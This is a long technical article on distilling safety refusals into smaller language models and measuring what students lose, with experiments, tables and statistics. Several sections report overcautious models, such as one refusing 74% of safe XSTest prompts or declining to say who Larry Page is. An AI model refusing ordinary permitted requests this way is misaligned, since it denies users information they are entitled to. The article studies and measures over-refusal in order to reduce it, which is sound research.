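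Size alone probably doesn't explain the split, because the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter students are almost the same size. The two that failed are the only ones that started from mathematics models, which may have had less general knowledge for judging whether a request is harmful. Every prompt in the training data called for a refusal, so the data didn't help them learn to make that judgment.

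Tests of general ability did not reveal the problem. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.7 across five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness before the repair, and 56.0 after it.

The China Unicom team used a larger set of about 50,000 examples, which mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning to protect the models' abilities. Averaged over the six students, recognition on CHiSafetyBench rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, refusal rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. All three averages were better than those of the ordinary chat models. R1 gained more than the students, with recognition up 20 points and refusal up 13. The team didn't test for over-refusal, but the results for RealSafe-R1 suggest it may have occurred.

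Much smaller fine-tuning datasets can also raise refusal rates. *STAR-1* reports an average safety improvement of 40% across four benchmarks from 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, with a small loss in reasoning ability. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 of those examples added to its original 1,000 training examples, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse somewhere in the reasoning, so the model still made excuses but had become less likely to act on them. Neither of their two safety tests measures over-refusal. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that gains from this kind of fine-tuning often fail to carry over from one model family to another.

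### Safety reasoning from a stronger teacher

Pathmanathan and Huang used six R1 students as teachers, along with QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. Each teacher received prompts with the relevant safety policy and wrote out its reasoning and a reply. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts, discarded replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, and trained six smaller chat models on the rest. This method, called deliberative alignment, is meant to teach a student to apply a policy that isn't in the prompt.

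They then tested the students on three sets of harmful prompts. These are the unsafe-response rates on WildJailbreak, the largest set, with 2,000 prompts, for five of the students and four of the teachers:

| Student | Before | R1 Llama 8B as teacher | R1 Qwen 32B as teacher | R1 Llama 70B as teacher | QwQ-32B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 48.1% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 37.6% |
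| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.1% | 26.5% | 24.0% | 18.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 18.7% | 11.0% | 25.6% | 47.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 24.8% | 25.0% | 35.5% | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 35.4% | 9.8% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 54.2% |

Most of the students taught by R1 models became safer, some by a wide margin. But larger teachers, which gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, didn't reliably produce safer students. The small Llama's rate of harmful replies more than doubled when it learned from the 70-billion-parameter teacher and fell when it learned from the 8-billion-parameter one. However, learning from the smallest teacher cut the 14-billion-parameter student's general performance by about half. Llama Guard 3 chose the training examples and also judged the test replies, so the true rates of harmful replies may be somewhat higher.

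The failures were often inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt, many prompts that had first produced an unsafe reply produced a safe one more than half the time. The trained student and its starting model also had more similar internal activations when both processed the same unsafe reply than when both processed the same safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the starting model and remains after the student learns the new reasoning.

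They used this to choose among the eight replies. If $h_{\text{new}}(r)$ and $h_{\text{old}}(r)$ are the two models' activations at the last token of reply $r$, they picked the reply with the lowest cosine similarity:

$$r^* = \arg\min_{r}\; \frac{h_{\text{new}}(r)\cdot h_{\text{old}}(r)}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}(r)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(r)\rVert}$$

When it used the same layer for every student, the method cut the unsafe-response rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. Picking a reply at random made almost no difference, and picking the reply in which the student was most confident made the rate considerably worse. The method still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning, so the extra training hadn't removed the old behaviour either.

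The similarity score may partly reflect whether a reply is a refusal. A reply that cites safety rules and declines is unlike what the starting model normally writes, while a helpful answer is similar to it whether or not the request is harmful. Choosing the least similar reply could therefore lower the unsafe-response rate by favouring refusals in general. The method reduced scores on a mathematics test by 8% and on a knowledge test by 11%, but neither test contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the method is most likely to refuse by mistake.

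## Teaching the boundary with matched harmful and harmless requests

Training only on refusals, as in *RealSafe-R1*, can't teach a model which requests it should still answer. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on both harmful and harmless requests. They wanted it to refuse political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion, but still answer factual questions about the same political topics.

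The refusals came from Qwen3-8B itself. The researchers prefixed each harmful request with an instruction to refuse, kept the replies that the guard model WildGuard classified as refusals, and trained Qwen3-8B to give those replies without the instruction. Because the teacher and student in this self-distillation are the same size, the experiment tests whether training can put a boundary in the right place, but can't show whether a smaller student would keep its teacher's boundary.

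### Pairs that share a topic

To mark the boundary, an automatic generator turned harmful training requests into pairs on the same subject, with one request asking for persuasion or manipulation and the other for facts. In one published pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful request asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious. Many assistants would write that argument, so "harmful" here means prohibited by one deployer's usage policy.

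The two kinds of request have different losses. If $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_0$ is the original model, then at each token

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \sum_k p_0(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(k \mid x)}{p_\theta(k \mid x)}$$

where $y$ is the next token of the refusal and $x$ is everything before it. The first loss is cross-entropy on the refusal, and the second is the KL divergence from the original model. On harmless requests, then, the model only has to stay as it was. This would also preserve any harmless request that the original wrongly refused, but the original refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts.

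### Requests the model would not refuse

A model told to refuse doesn't always do so. With one attempt per request, 8,009 of 40,293 harmful requests (19.88%) produced no refusal that WildGuard accepted. The usual practice is to drop such requests from the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues call this the coverage gap and suspect that the dropped requests are the hardest examples, since the model answered them even when told to refuse. Retrying with new samples and stronger instructions left 79 requests (0.20%) without an accepted refusal.

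An experiment by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, shows how much damage this kind of selection can do. They sampled five replies to each prompt without any instruction to refuse, and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely with probability $a$ passes this filter with probability $a^5$, which is 59% when $a$ is 0.9 and 3% when $a$ is 0.5. Training on the remaining prompts didn't help Qwen3-8B. Its failure rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and XSTest's safe prompts, was 19.6% before training and 21.3% after. It was 4.5% when the training replies were generated with an instruction to refuse. But this filter is much harsher than dropping a fifth of the prompts, and leaving out the instruction changed the replies as well as the selection of prompts.

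In the political experiments, retrying the requests that had failed to draw a refusal had no consistent advantage over giving each one a generic refusal copied from another request. Copying also takes less computation. After 12 passes through the data, with the same harmless examples added, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of manipulative requests with retries and 79.5% with copied refusals. The 7-billion-parameter R1 student refused 54.4% with retries and 79.2% with copied refusals. Some requests may have failed to draw a refusal because they weren't clearly harmful, and forcing a refusal for those would teach the model to refuse too much.

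*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gap by not collecting refusals. The student writes its own reply to each request, and a frozen copy of the model, given a safety instruction, supplies the target probabilities for every token. No request drops out, but the frozen copy must still tend to refuse. The paper tests three instructions on each of three models. For every model, instructions that turned more of the frozen copy's unsafe replies into safe ones produced safer students.

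### Refusal that spread beyond politics

One configuration in the political study shows that a low unsafe-response rate can be misleading. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for four passes on refusals alone, using retries to fill the gap. Its refusal rate on manipulative political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its average unsafe-response rate on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which are mostly unrelated to politics, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Judged by these rates alone, training on political refusals would appear to have made the model almost perfectly safe.

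But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74% of the 250 safe prompts. The model refused harmless questions about other subjects nearly as often as it refused the manipulation requests it had trained on. The o1-mini students trained without boundary replies could have had the same problem.

Adding harmless examples changed both sides of the trade. These are results after 12 passes, averaged over two runs except for the original model. The last two columns come from 1,539 pairs kept out of training:

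| Training data | Manipulation refused | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 95.6% | 63.6% |
| Refusals and the model's own answers to general harmless requests | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% |
| Refusals, another model's answers to those requests, and harmless halves of pairs | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 87.4% | 1.8% |

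Once the model had harmless examples to learn from, its unsafe-response rate on the general tests went back up to about 20%. Most of the fall to near zero therefore seems to have come from indiscriminate refusal. (The refusals in the last two rows came from single attempts instead of retries, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.)

The table also shows that general harmless examples don't teach the model the boundary. In the third row, over-refusal on XSTest is almost back to normal, but the model still refuses 31% of the harmless political questions that resemble harmful ones, so a developer who checked only XSTest would miss the problem.

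A model can become much safer in general without refusing everything. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on many kinds of harmful request, together with harmless ones. The trained model gave unsafe responses 5.6% of the time on average across the same three tests, and it refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. That 1.2% may understate how often it refuses harmless requests. When Fu and colleagues repeated the method, updating all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, their model refused 1.3% of XSTest's safe prompts but 14.9% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The original model had refused 0.5% of those.

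It also mattered who had written the harmless answers. After four passes on single-attempt refusals, XSTest over-refusal was 15.2% with another model's answers and 5.2% with Qwen3-8B's own. This is surprising, because the loss on harmless examples doesn't train the model to reproduce the answer, only to match its old probabilities given that text. Training on another model's answers probably did less to protect Qwen's behaviour on its own answers, because it would rarely write such text itself. However, the researchers had also checked that Qwen's own answers weren't refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

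### What the harmless halves changed

The most direct test of the pairs compared two versions of Qwen3-8B after four passes, one trained with 4,986 harmless halves and one without. On the 1,539 held-out pairs, wrong refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%. Correct refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. Averaging the error rates on the two sides gives

$$\frac{32.94 + (100 - 91.88)}{2} = 20.5\% \quad\text{before,}\qquad \frac{4.16 + (100 - 87.72)}{2} = 8.2\% \quad\text{after.}$$

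The improvement is far larger than the variation between training runs, which never exceeded 6.5 points on the harmless halves. WildGuard both selected the training refusals and classified the test replies, so the absolute rates are less certain than the difference between the two models.

The average treats both errors as equally bad, and few deployers would. In numbers of requests, the harmless halves prevented 443 wrong refusals and let through 64 more manipulative requests. That is a good exchange if answering one manipulative request costs less than about seven wrong refusals. The break-even point also depends on how common manipulation is. If a share $h$ of borderline requests is harmful, it becomes

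$$\frac{32.94 - 4.16}{91.88 - 87.72} \times \frac{1-h}{h} = 6.9 \times \frac{1-h}{h}$$

If one request in ten is harmful, the extra training does more harm than good only if answering a manipulative request is more than about 62 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Including the harmless halves would almost certainly be right for a civics tutor, whose pupils mostly ask honest questions, but might not be for a public body that could be blamed for producing propaganda. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) argues for favouring recall in safety-critical uses and accepts a 9.8-point fall in precision, because a missed harmful prompt can cause real harm while a false alarm "merely results in an unnecessary refusal". On political subjects, that understates the harm of false alarms, since too much refusal can keep people from legitimate civic information.

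The harmless halves also helped the 7-billion-parameter R1 student. Trained without them, it refused 82.0% of harmless halves and 85.3% of harmful ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Trained with them, it refused 28.7% and 81.0%. The same student became worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in *RealSafe-R1*, where its training data contained only refusals. It could evidently learn such a distinction when the data contained one, so a lack of general knowledge probably wasn't the whole reason for that failure. It still wrongly refused harmless requests much more often than Qwen3-8B did.

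### Cues other than intent

Both example pairs from López-Ávila and colleagues match a harmless question, beginning with "What", with a harmful instruction, beginning with "Advocate" or "Write". If most of the pairs look like this, a model could get them right by answering questions and refusing instructions, regardless of what the user wants. The held-out pairs wouldn't expose this, because the same generator made them, though from an earlier set of political prompts. Factual instructions and manipulative questions would be a better test.

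*The Safety Operator* (2026) describes a set of 200 pairs that removes this cue. Both requests in each pair are direct instructions of 12 to 14 words and share their key nouns. The harmless requests also avoid phrases about preventing harm, because models easily classify requests with such phrases as safe and never refuse them. Models refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless requests, so many of them were borderline.

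Some evidence suggests that harmless examples help mainly on prompts similar to them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors and added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language to their training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on similar prompts but mostly remained on harmless prompts from other sources, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. In one of the political experiments, training on the harmless halves of the pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong refusals on held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%.

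To deal with that other error, López-Ávila and colleagues built a separate set of 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about shooting in competitive games or liquidating a company's assets. Adding it to the refusal data sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Developers may therefore need some harmless examples that resemble the forbidden requests in topic and others that resemble them in wording.

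*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how such cues can mislead a guard model. Karne fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on ordinary chat requests as harmless examples and 450 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The guard then caught 98% of indirectly worded harmful test requests that a chat model would have answered, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had seen that style only under the "unsafe" label. When Karne rewrote the harmless training prompts in the same three ways, these false alarms fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful test requests.

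Harmless examples without matching harmful ones caused the opposite error. Karne added 1,350 safe requests from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test set whose requests resemble harmful ones and are often indirectly worded. The guard's recall on persuasively worded harmful requests then fell from 36% to under 4%, apparently because it had learned to associate that style with safe requests. Matching prevents both errors because each style of wording appears under both labels.

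### Holding a guard to its old scores

The guard trained on matched wordings still had a problem with dangerous-sounding words. It flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 0.4% before fine-tuning. Karne tried two remedies. The first was a second set of harmless requests containing words such as "kill", again in three wordings. The second was a distillation term, which applies only to harmless text and penalises the guard for moving away from its own earlier scores:

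$$w \sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the fine-tuned guard's probability for verdict $k$ (safe, unsafe or controversial), $t_k$ is the original guard's, and $w$ is a weight, set to 1. As with Qwen3-8B, the teacher is the model's former self, and it has a say only on harmless requests. The remedies were added one after the other, and each row below includes the changes above it. Every guard uses a threshold at which it flags 1% of ordinary chat prompts:

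| Guard | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, indirect harmful requests | Average recall, 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Matched wordings | 9.4% | 88.9% | 55.3% |
| Harmless requests with harm words | 6.8% | 90.2% | 53.1% |
| Distillation term | 4.8% | 87.6% | 52.4% |

Together, the two remedies halved the false alarms. Recall fell from 36% to 23% on persuasively worded requests but rose from 69% to 74% on three adversarial test sets. In the table, the distillation term accounts for only the last two percentage points of the fall in false alarms, about five of XSTest's 250 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the drop in average recall came before the term was added.

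The effect was larger on Llama Guard 3. With both remedies, false alarms on XSTest fell from 29.6% to 13.3% and average recall rose from 44.0% to 47.5%. Karne didn't test the remedies separately on that guard, so the distillation term's share of the improvement is unknown.

### A teacher that refuses almost everything

Instructing a model to refuse can be a weak way to make it a teacher, and not only because of the coverage gap. In *SafeSteer*, a safety instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average unsafe-response rate on seven tests only from 4.59% to 4.46%. Adding a refusal direction to the model's activations at every token cut the rate to zero but made the model useless as an assistant. Another model steered the same way declined to say who Larry Page is.

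The student therefore had to copy this teacher selectively. It trained on only 100 requests, all harmful, and wrote its own replies to them. The loss compared teacher and student on just 50 tokens that steering had made much more likely, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". With teacher probabilities $p$, student probabilities $q$ and the set $S$ of chosen tokens, it was

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

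All other tokens were left out, to keep the student's general abilities intact.

Across four models, the teachers refused 95% to 100% of 805 ordinary harmless instructions, while the students refused 1.2% to 4.0%, close to the original models' 1.4% to 2.2%. The students were meant to differ from their teachers on these requests, and they did so on more than nine in ten. If they had been judged by how often they agreed with their teachers on these instructions, every student would have looked like a failed copy.

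The students differed in how much they learned about harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe-response rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while its refusals of the harmless instructions rose only from 1.4% to 2.7%, so it learned much of its teacher's caution toward harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's unsafe-response rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, although its teacher's was zero. Llama-3-8B stayed helpful at least partly because training hardly changed it.

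A teacher that refuses selectively would need fewer such restrictions. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives one copy of a model, the teacher, a written safety policy and trains a second copy to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the policy. A deployer could change the boundary by rewriting the policy and training again, if the teacher applies the policy correctly to borderline requests.

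## How to measure the loss for a new teacher and student

The cases so far vary too much for a developer to predict from them what a new student will lose. Measuring the loss takes six steps:

1. State which of the teacher's behaviours the student should keep, and how large a loss is acceptable.
2. Collect boundary pairs, and sets of inputs unlike the training data.
3. Run the teacher, the student and the undistilled student on the same items.
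4. Repeat the runs to find how often the teacher disagrees with itself.
5. If the models are guards, compare them at equal false-positive rates.
6. Report disagreement separately for inputs near the teacher's boundary and far from it.

### What to keep and what to test it on

Before any testing, the developer has to choose a margin, the largest change in the refusal rate that would make no practical difference. A developer who has already seen the results can always choose a margin that the student meets. Harmful and harmless requests each need their own margin. Wang sets no universal limits, since a loss that is tolerable in a creative-writing assistant may be unacceptable elsewhere. For students that have to refuse harmful requests, Wang recommends testing with unsafe requests near the boundary, difficult harmless requests and multilingual jailbreaks.

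Developers rarely do this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or the item-by-item outputs a reader would need to check the claim.

Matched harmful and harmless requests, like the political pairs above, test the boundary directly. The developer also needs to test languages, wordings and attacks that the distillation data lacked, because a model may be unsure much more often on unfamiliar inputs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured this for a small model that picks one option from a fixed list. An item was a close call if the top option was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. Close calls made up 4% of items in data like the model's training data and 59% in public test sets. That difference explained much of why the same compression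 changed more decisions on the public sets.

### Finding the borderline inputs

A request that a person considers borderline may not be near a model's refusal boundary. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four chat models 300 requests at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of the requests labelled "borderline" and 57% of those labelled "likely harmful". A developer therefore has to find the teacher's borderline inputs by sampling its responses repeatedly or by using its scores.

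Repeated sampling means sending the teacher the same request many times and counting the refusals. Gondil's experiment collected only about three responses per request, one to the original wording and one to each of two paraphrases, so it could hardly have found requests with a refusal rate near 50%. With three responses, the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Gondil found at most one request per model with a rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models rarely have near-even odds of refusing or answering. But even a request that a model refuses exactly half the time would fall outside that range when measured with three responses. Between 18 and 75 requests per model got mixed responses, and the true refusal rate for some of those may have been close to 50%.

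Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For 7.9% of prompts, the most common label applied to only 40% to 60% of the responses. Close calls are therefore more common than Gondil's result suggests, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some of Larsen's prompts may have alternated between partial and full compliance without any refusals.

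Many of the unstable prompts concerned copyright. In Larsen's analysis of one Llama model, 89% of the 112 copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request shared a label. A developer who collects the most unstable prompts could end up testing mostly copyright, so it's better to sample within each kind of harm.

The number of responses also limits what sampling can find. If a teacher refuses a prompt with probability $r$, the chance that $k$ responses all give the same decision is

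$$r^k + (1-r)^k$$

A prompt that the teacher answers one time in ten will show no variation 59% of the time with five responses, and 12% of the time with 20. Larsen recommends between one and ten responses, depending on how random the sampling is, to identify a model's usual decision, but measuring how often the model departs from that decision takes more.

Score margins take less compute to measure because each prompt needs only one run. A guard's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) used this method with classifiers that read a chat model's internal activations. It ran separate tests on the 20%, 30% and 50% of prompts whose scores were closest to 0.5.

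A chat model has no such score, but a developer with access to its probabilities can build a rough one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probabilities of a fixed set $\mathcal{S}$ of refusal phrases:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} P(y \mid x)$$

Any fixed set of refusal openings will miss some refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored prompts by the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would begin its reply with "I can't", the opening of about 88% of its refusals. A refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only about 76% of the time. Such a score can help choose which prompts to sample repeatedly, but it's too crude to replace the sampling. For a teacher like o1-mini, whose probabilities aren't available, sampling is the only option.

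Both methods find prompts on which the teacher is unsure. The worst failures may be on prompts that the teacher always refuses but the student answers, so the test set should also include prompts near the student's boundary and a random sample of the rest.

### Running three models on the same items

The undistilled student helps to explain each disagreement. Suppose the teacher refuses a harmful prompt and the student answers it. If the undistilled student refused that prompt, training removed a refusal. If it answered, training failed to add one. In the first case, the developer might look for training data that weakened refusal, and in the second, for kinds of harmful request that the data left out. (A student of an independent teacher, the control that Stanton and colleagues used, would show how much of the agreement comes from copying.)

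This comparison is not very informative if the student started from a pretrained model without chat training, as most of the R1 students did, because such a model refuses few requests even before distillation. A better control is the same model fine-tuned on the same prompts with answers from another source.

All three models should have the same system prompt, reply limit and judge, and each should use the chat template it will have in deployment. Small differences in scoring can affect results more than differences between models. In one of Singh's checks, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised its score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%. Evaluators should also check the judge for errors, answer by answer and separately for each model.

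### How often the teacher disagrees with itself

Some disagreement between teacher and student would occur even if distillation were perfect, because two runs of the same model can differ. Larsen ran each model five times at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and the label still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Rounding differences in the hardware probably caused some of the changes, and inconsistency in the judge caused others.

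Models that only choose among fixed options, as guards do, are steadier. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two of them, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,400 questions. They wanted to know how many decisions would change for reasons other than quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits:

| What changed | Decisions changed, of 2,400 |
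|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0 to 22 |
| Different serving software | 6 to 16 |
| Different batch size | 8 to 15 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21 to 51 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 84 to 139 |

The effect of 4-bit quantization is clearly larger than the noise, but the smallest 8-bit effect is about as large as the largest restart effect. If a guard and its student differed on 20 of these questions, a developer couldn't attribute the difference to distillation without restarting the teacher and counting again.

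For chat models, a short calculation separates noise from a real difference. Let $r_T$ and $r_S$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student refuse a given prompt. If their responses are independent, they disagree with probability

$$D = r_T(1-r_S) + r_S(1-r_T)$$

Two runs of the teacher disagree with probability $2r_T(1-r_T)$, and two runs of the student with probability $2r_S(1-r_S)$. Subtracting the average of these from $D$ leaves

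$$D - \big[r_T(1-r_T) + r_S(1-r_S)\big] = (r_T - r_S)^2$$

The remainder is zero only if both models refuse the prompt equally often. Suppose that, over a test set, teacher and student disagree on 20% of prompts, the teacher disagrees with itself on 8% and the student with itself on 12%. Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreement rates from 20% leaves a remainder of 10%, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 32 percentage points between the models' refusal rates on a prompt ($\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$). Half of the measured disagreement would be noise, and the other half would reflect a large shift in the boundary.

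The developer should use fresh responses for this calculation. If the developer chose prompts because the teacher's first responses to them were split, those responses will make the prompts look more unstable than they are.

### Comparing guards at equal false-positive rates

DistilBERT caught more harm than its teacher, perhaps because it recognised harm better or perhaps only because it flagged more overall. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left every threshold at 0.5, partly because their development data contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on that data would have lowered the thresholds without showing how many more false alarms this caused.

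Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two possibilities. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that a model flags or refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts better. A lower $c$ means that it flags or refuses more readily. The published counts for the CPU guards give these values:

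| Guard | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | $d'$ | $c$ | Estimated recall at the teacher's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% | 2.29 | 0.51 | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 2.32 | 0.61 | 74% |
| DistilBERT | 77.1% | 10.3% | 2.01 | 0.26 | 63% |

The order of the two students reverses at the teacher's false-positive rate, where DistilBERT would catch about ten percentage points less harm than its teacher and the Qwen student would catch about as much as the teacher. Most of the Qwen student's apparent loss therefore seems to come from a stricter threshold, and DistilBERT's apparent gain from a looser one. These estimates assume that scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, which results from one threshold per model can't confirm.

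A developer who has saved the scores doesn't need that assumption. The developer finds the threshold at which each guard flags, say, 3% of a set of harmless prompts, then uses those thresholds to compare the guards' decisions on each of a set of new prompts. If most of the disagreement disappears, the student's threshold had moved. If it remains, the student ranks prompts differently from the teacher, and no single threshold will fix that.

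Comparing classifiers at a low false-positive rate also reveals differences that summaries over all thresholds hide. Sim and Park compared two classifiers whose areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve, one such summary, differed by only 0.014, but at a 3% false-positive rate the better classifier caught 7.9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. Measuring a low rate takes many harmless prompts, though, because a 1% rate on 600 of them is only six false alarms.

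The right threshold can also differ between languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three chat models in 23 languages. Average refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of online text to 43.9% in those with the least. Yet a harmfulness score computed from the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of the low-resource languages. Harmful prompts scored lower in these languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages was too high. One or two examples of each kind of prompt were often enough to set a better one. A developer should match guards separately in each language and also report results at the threshold that users will actually get.

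Chat models have no threshold to adjust, but $d'$ and $c$ still apply to their refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 chat models with different system prompts. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing (average $c$ of 0.30) than when it stressed answering (0.55). The system prompt had much less effect on $d'$. A student that has only become less willing to refuse might therefore recover with a better system prompt, while one whose $d'$ has fallen probably needs more training.

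Distillation can change how readily a model acts with no significant change in how well it recognises when action is warranted. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found this in four models acting as agents. The researchers steered a copy of each model to be more or less ready to act, then distilled that copy into the original model.

### What a small net change can hide

Much of the best evidence on hidden disagreement comes from quantization. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Across seven tests, six quantization methods kept accuracy within about two points of the original, but all but one produced many flips, up to 13.6% of answers. Removing layers or weights had a similar effect.

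According to Dutta and colleagues, the gains and losses nearly cancel because a good model's wrong answers, though fewer than its right ones, are easier to change. The margin between the model's two most likely answers tends to be smaller when it is wrong. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a general-knowledge test, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

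Singh's August 2026 audit shows how common this is, using public records of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a particular test. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they still differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong.

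These figures can't predict the disagreement rate after distillation. A quantized model keeps its original's weights with small errors added, whereas a distilled student usually has entirely different weights and could disagree with its teacher more often. But gains and losses can cancel in the same way for any two models.

Margins also help to explain which decisions change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied quantized reward models, which score replies so that developers can train chat models on the better ones. It treats quantization as random noise added to the original margin $m$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

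$$P(\text{decision changes}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The probability that a decision changes is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at one standard deviation and 2% at two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of the decisions that changed had original margins below two standard deviations.

Reporting disagreement by the teacher's margin therefore shows what kind of loss a student has. If nearly all disagreements occur at small margins, the student behaves like a slightly noisy copy. Disagreements at large margins mean that the student's decisions differ even where the teacher's confidence is high, and someone should read those cases individually. For a chat model without usable scores, the developer can instead group prompts by how often the teacher refuses them.

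### Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence

McNemar's test checks whether two models differ in how often they refuse the same set of prompts. It uses only the prompts on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the teacher refuses and $s$ the number that only the student refuses. If the models have the same overall refusal rate, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

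$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-s)^2}{b+s}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A lower value doesn't show that the models are the same. Ten disagreements split seven to three give only 1.6, so a small test can miss even a large difference.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The developer has to show that the net change is smaller than the margin. For $n$ prompts, the net change is $\delta = (s-b)/n$, and its approximate 90% confidence interval is

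$$\delta \pm 1.645 \times \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + s - \frac{(b-s)^2}{n}\,}$$

The models are equivalent within a margin $m$ if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, one for each end, and each test has a 5% error rate.

The number of prompts needed depends on the disagreement rate $d$:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times d}{m^2}$$

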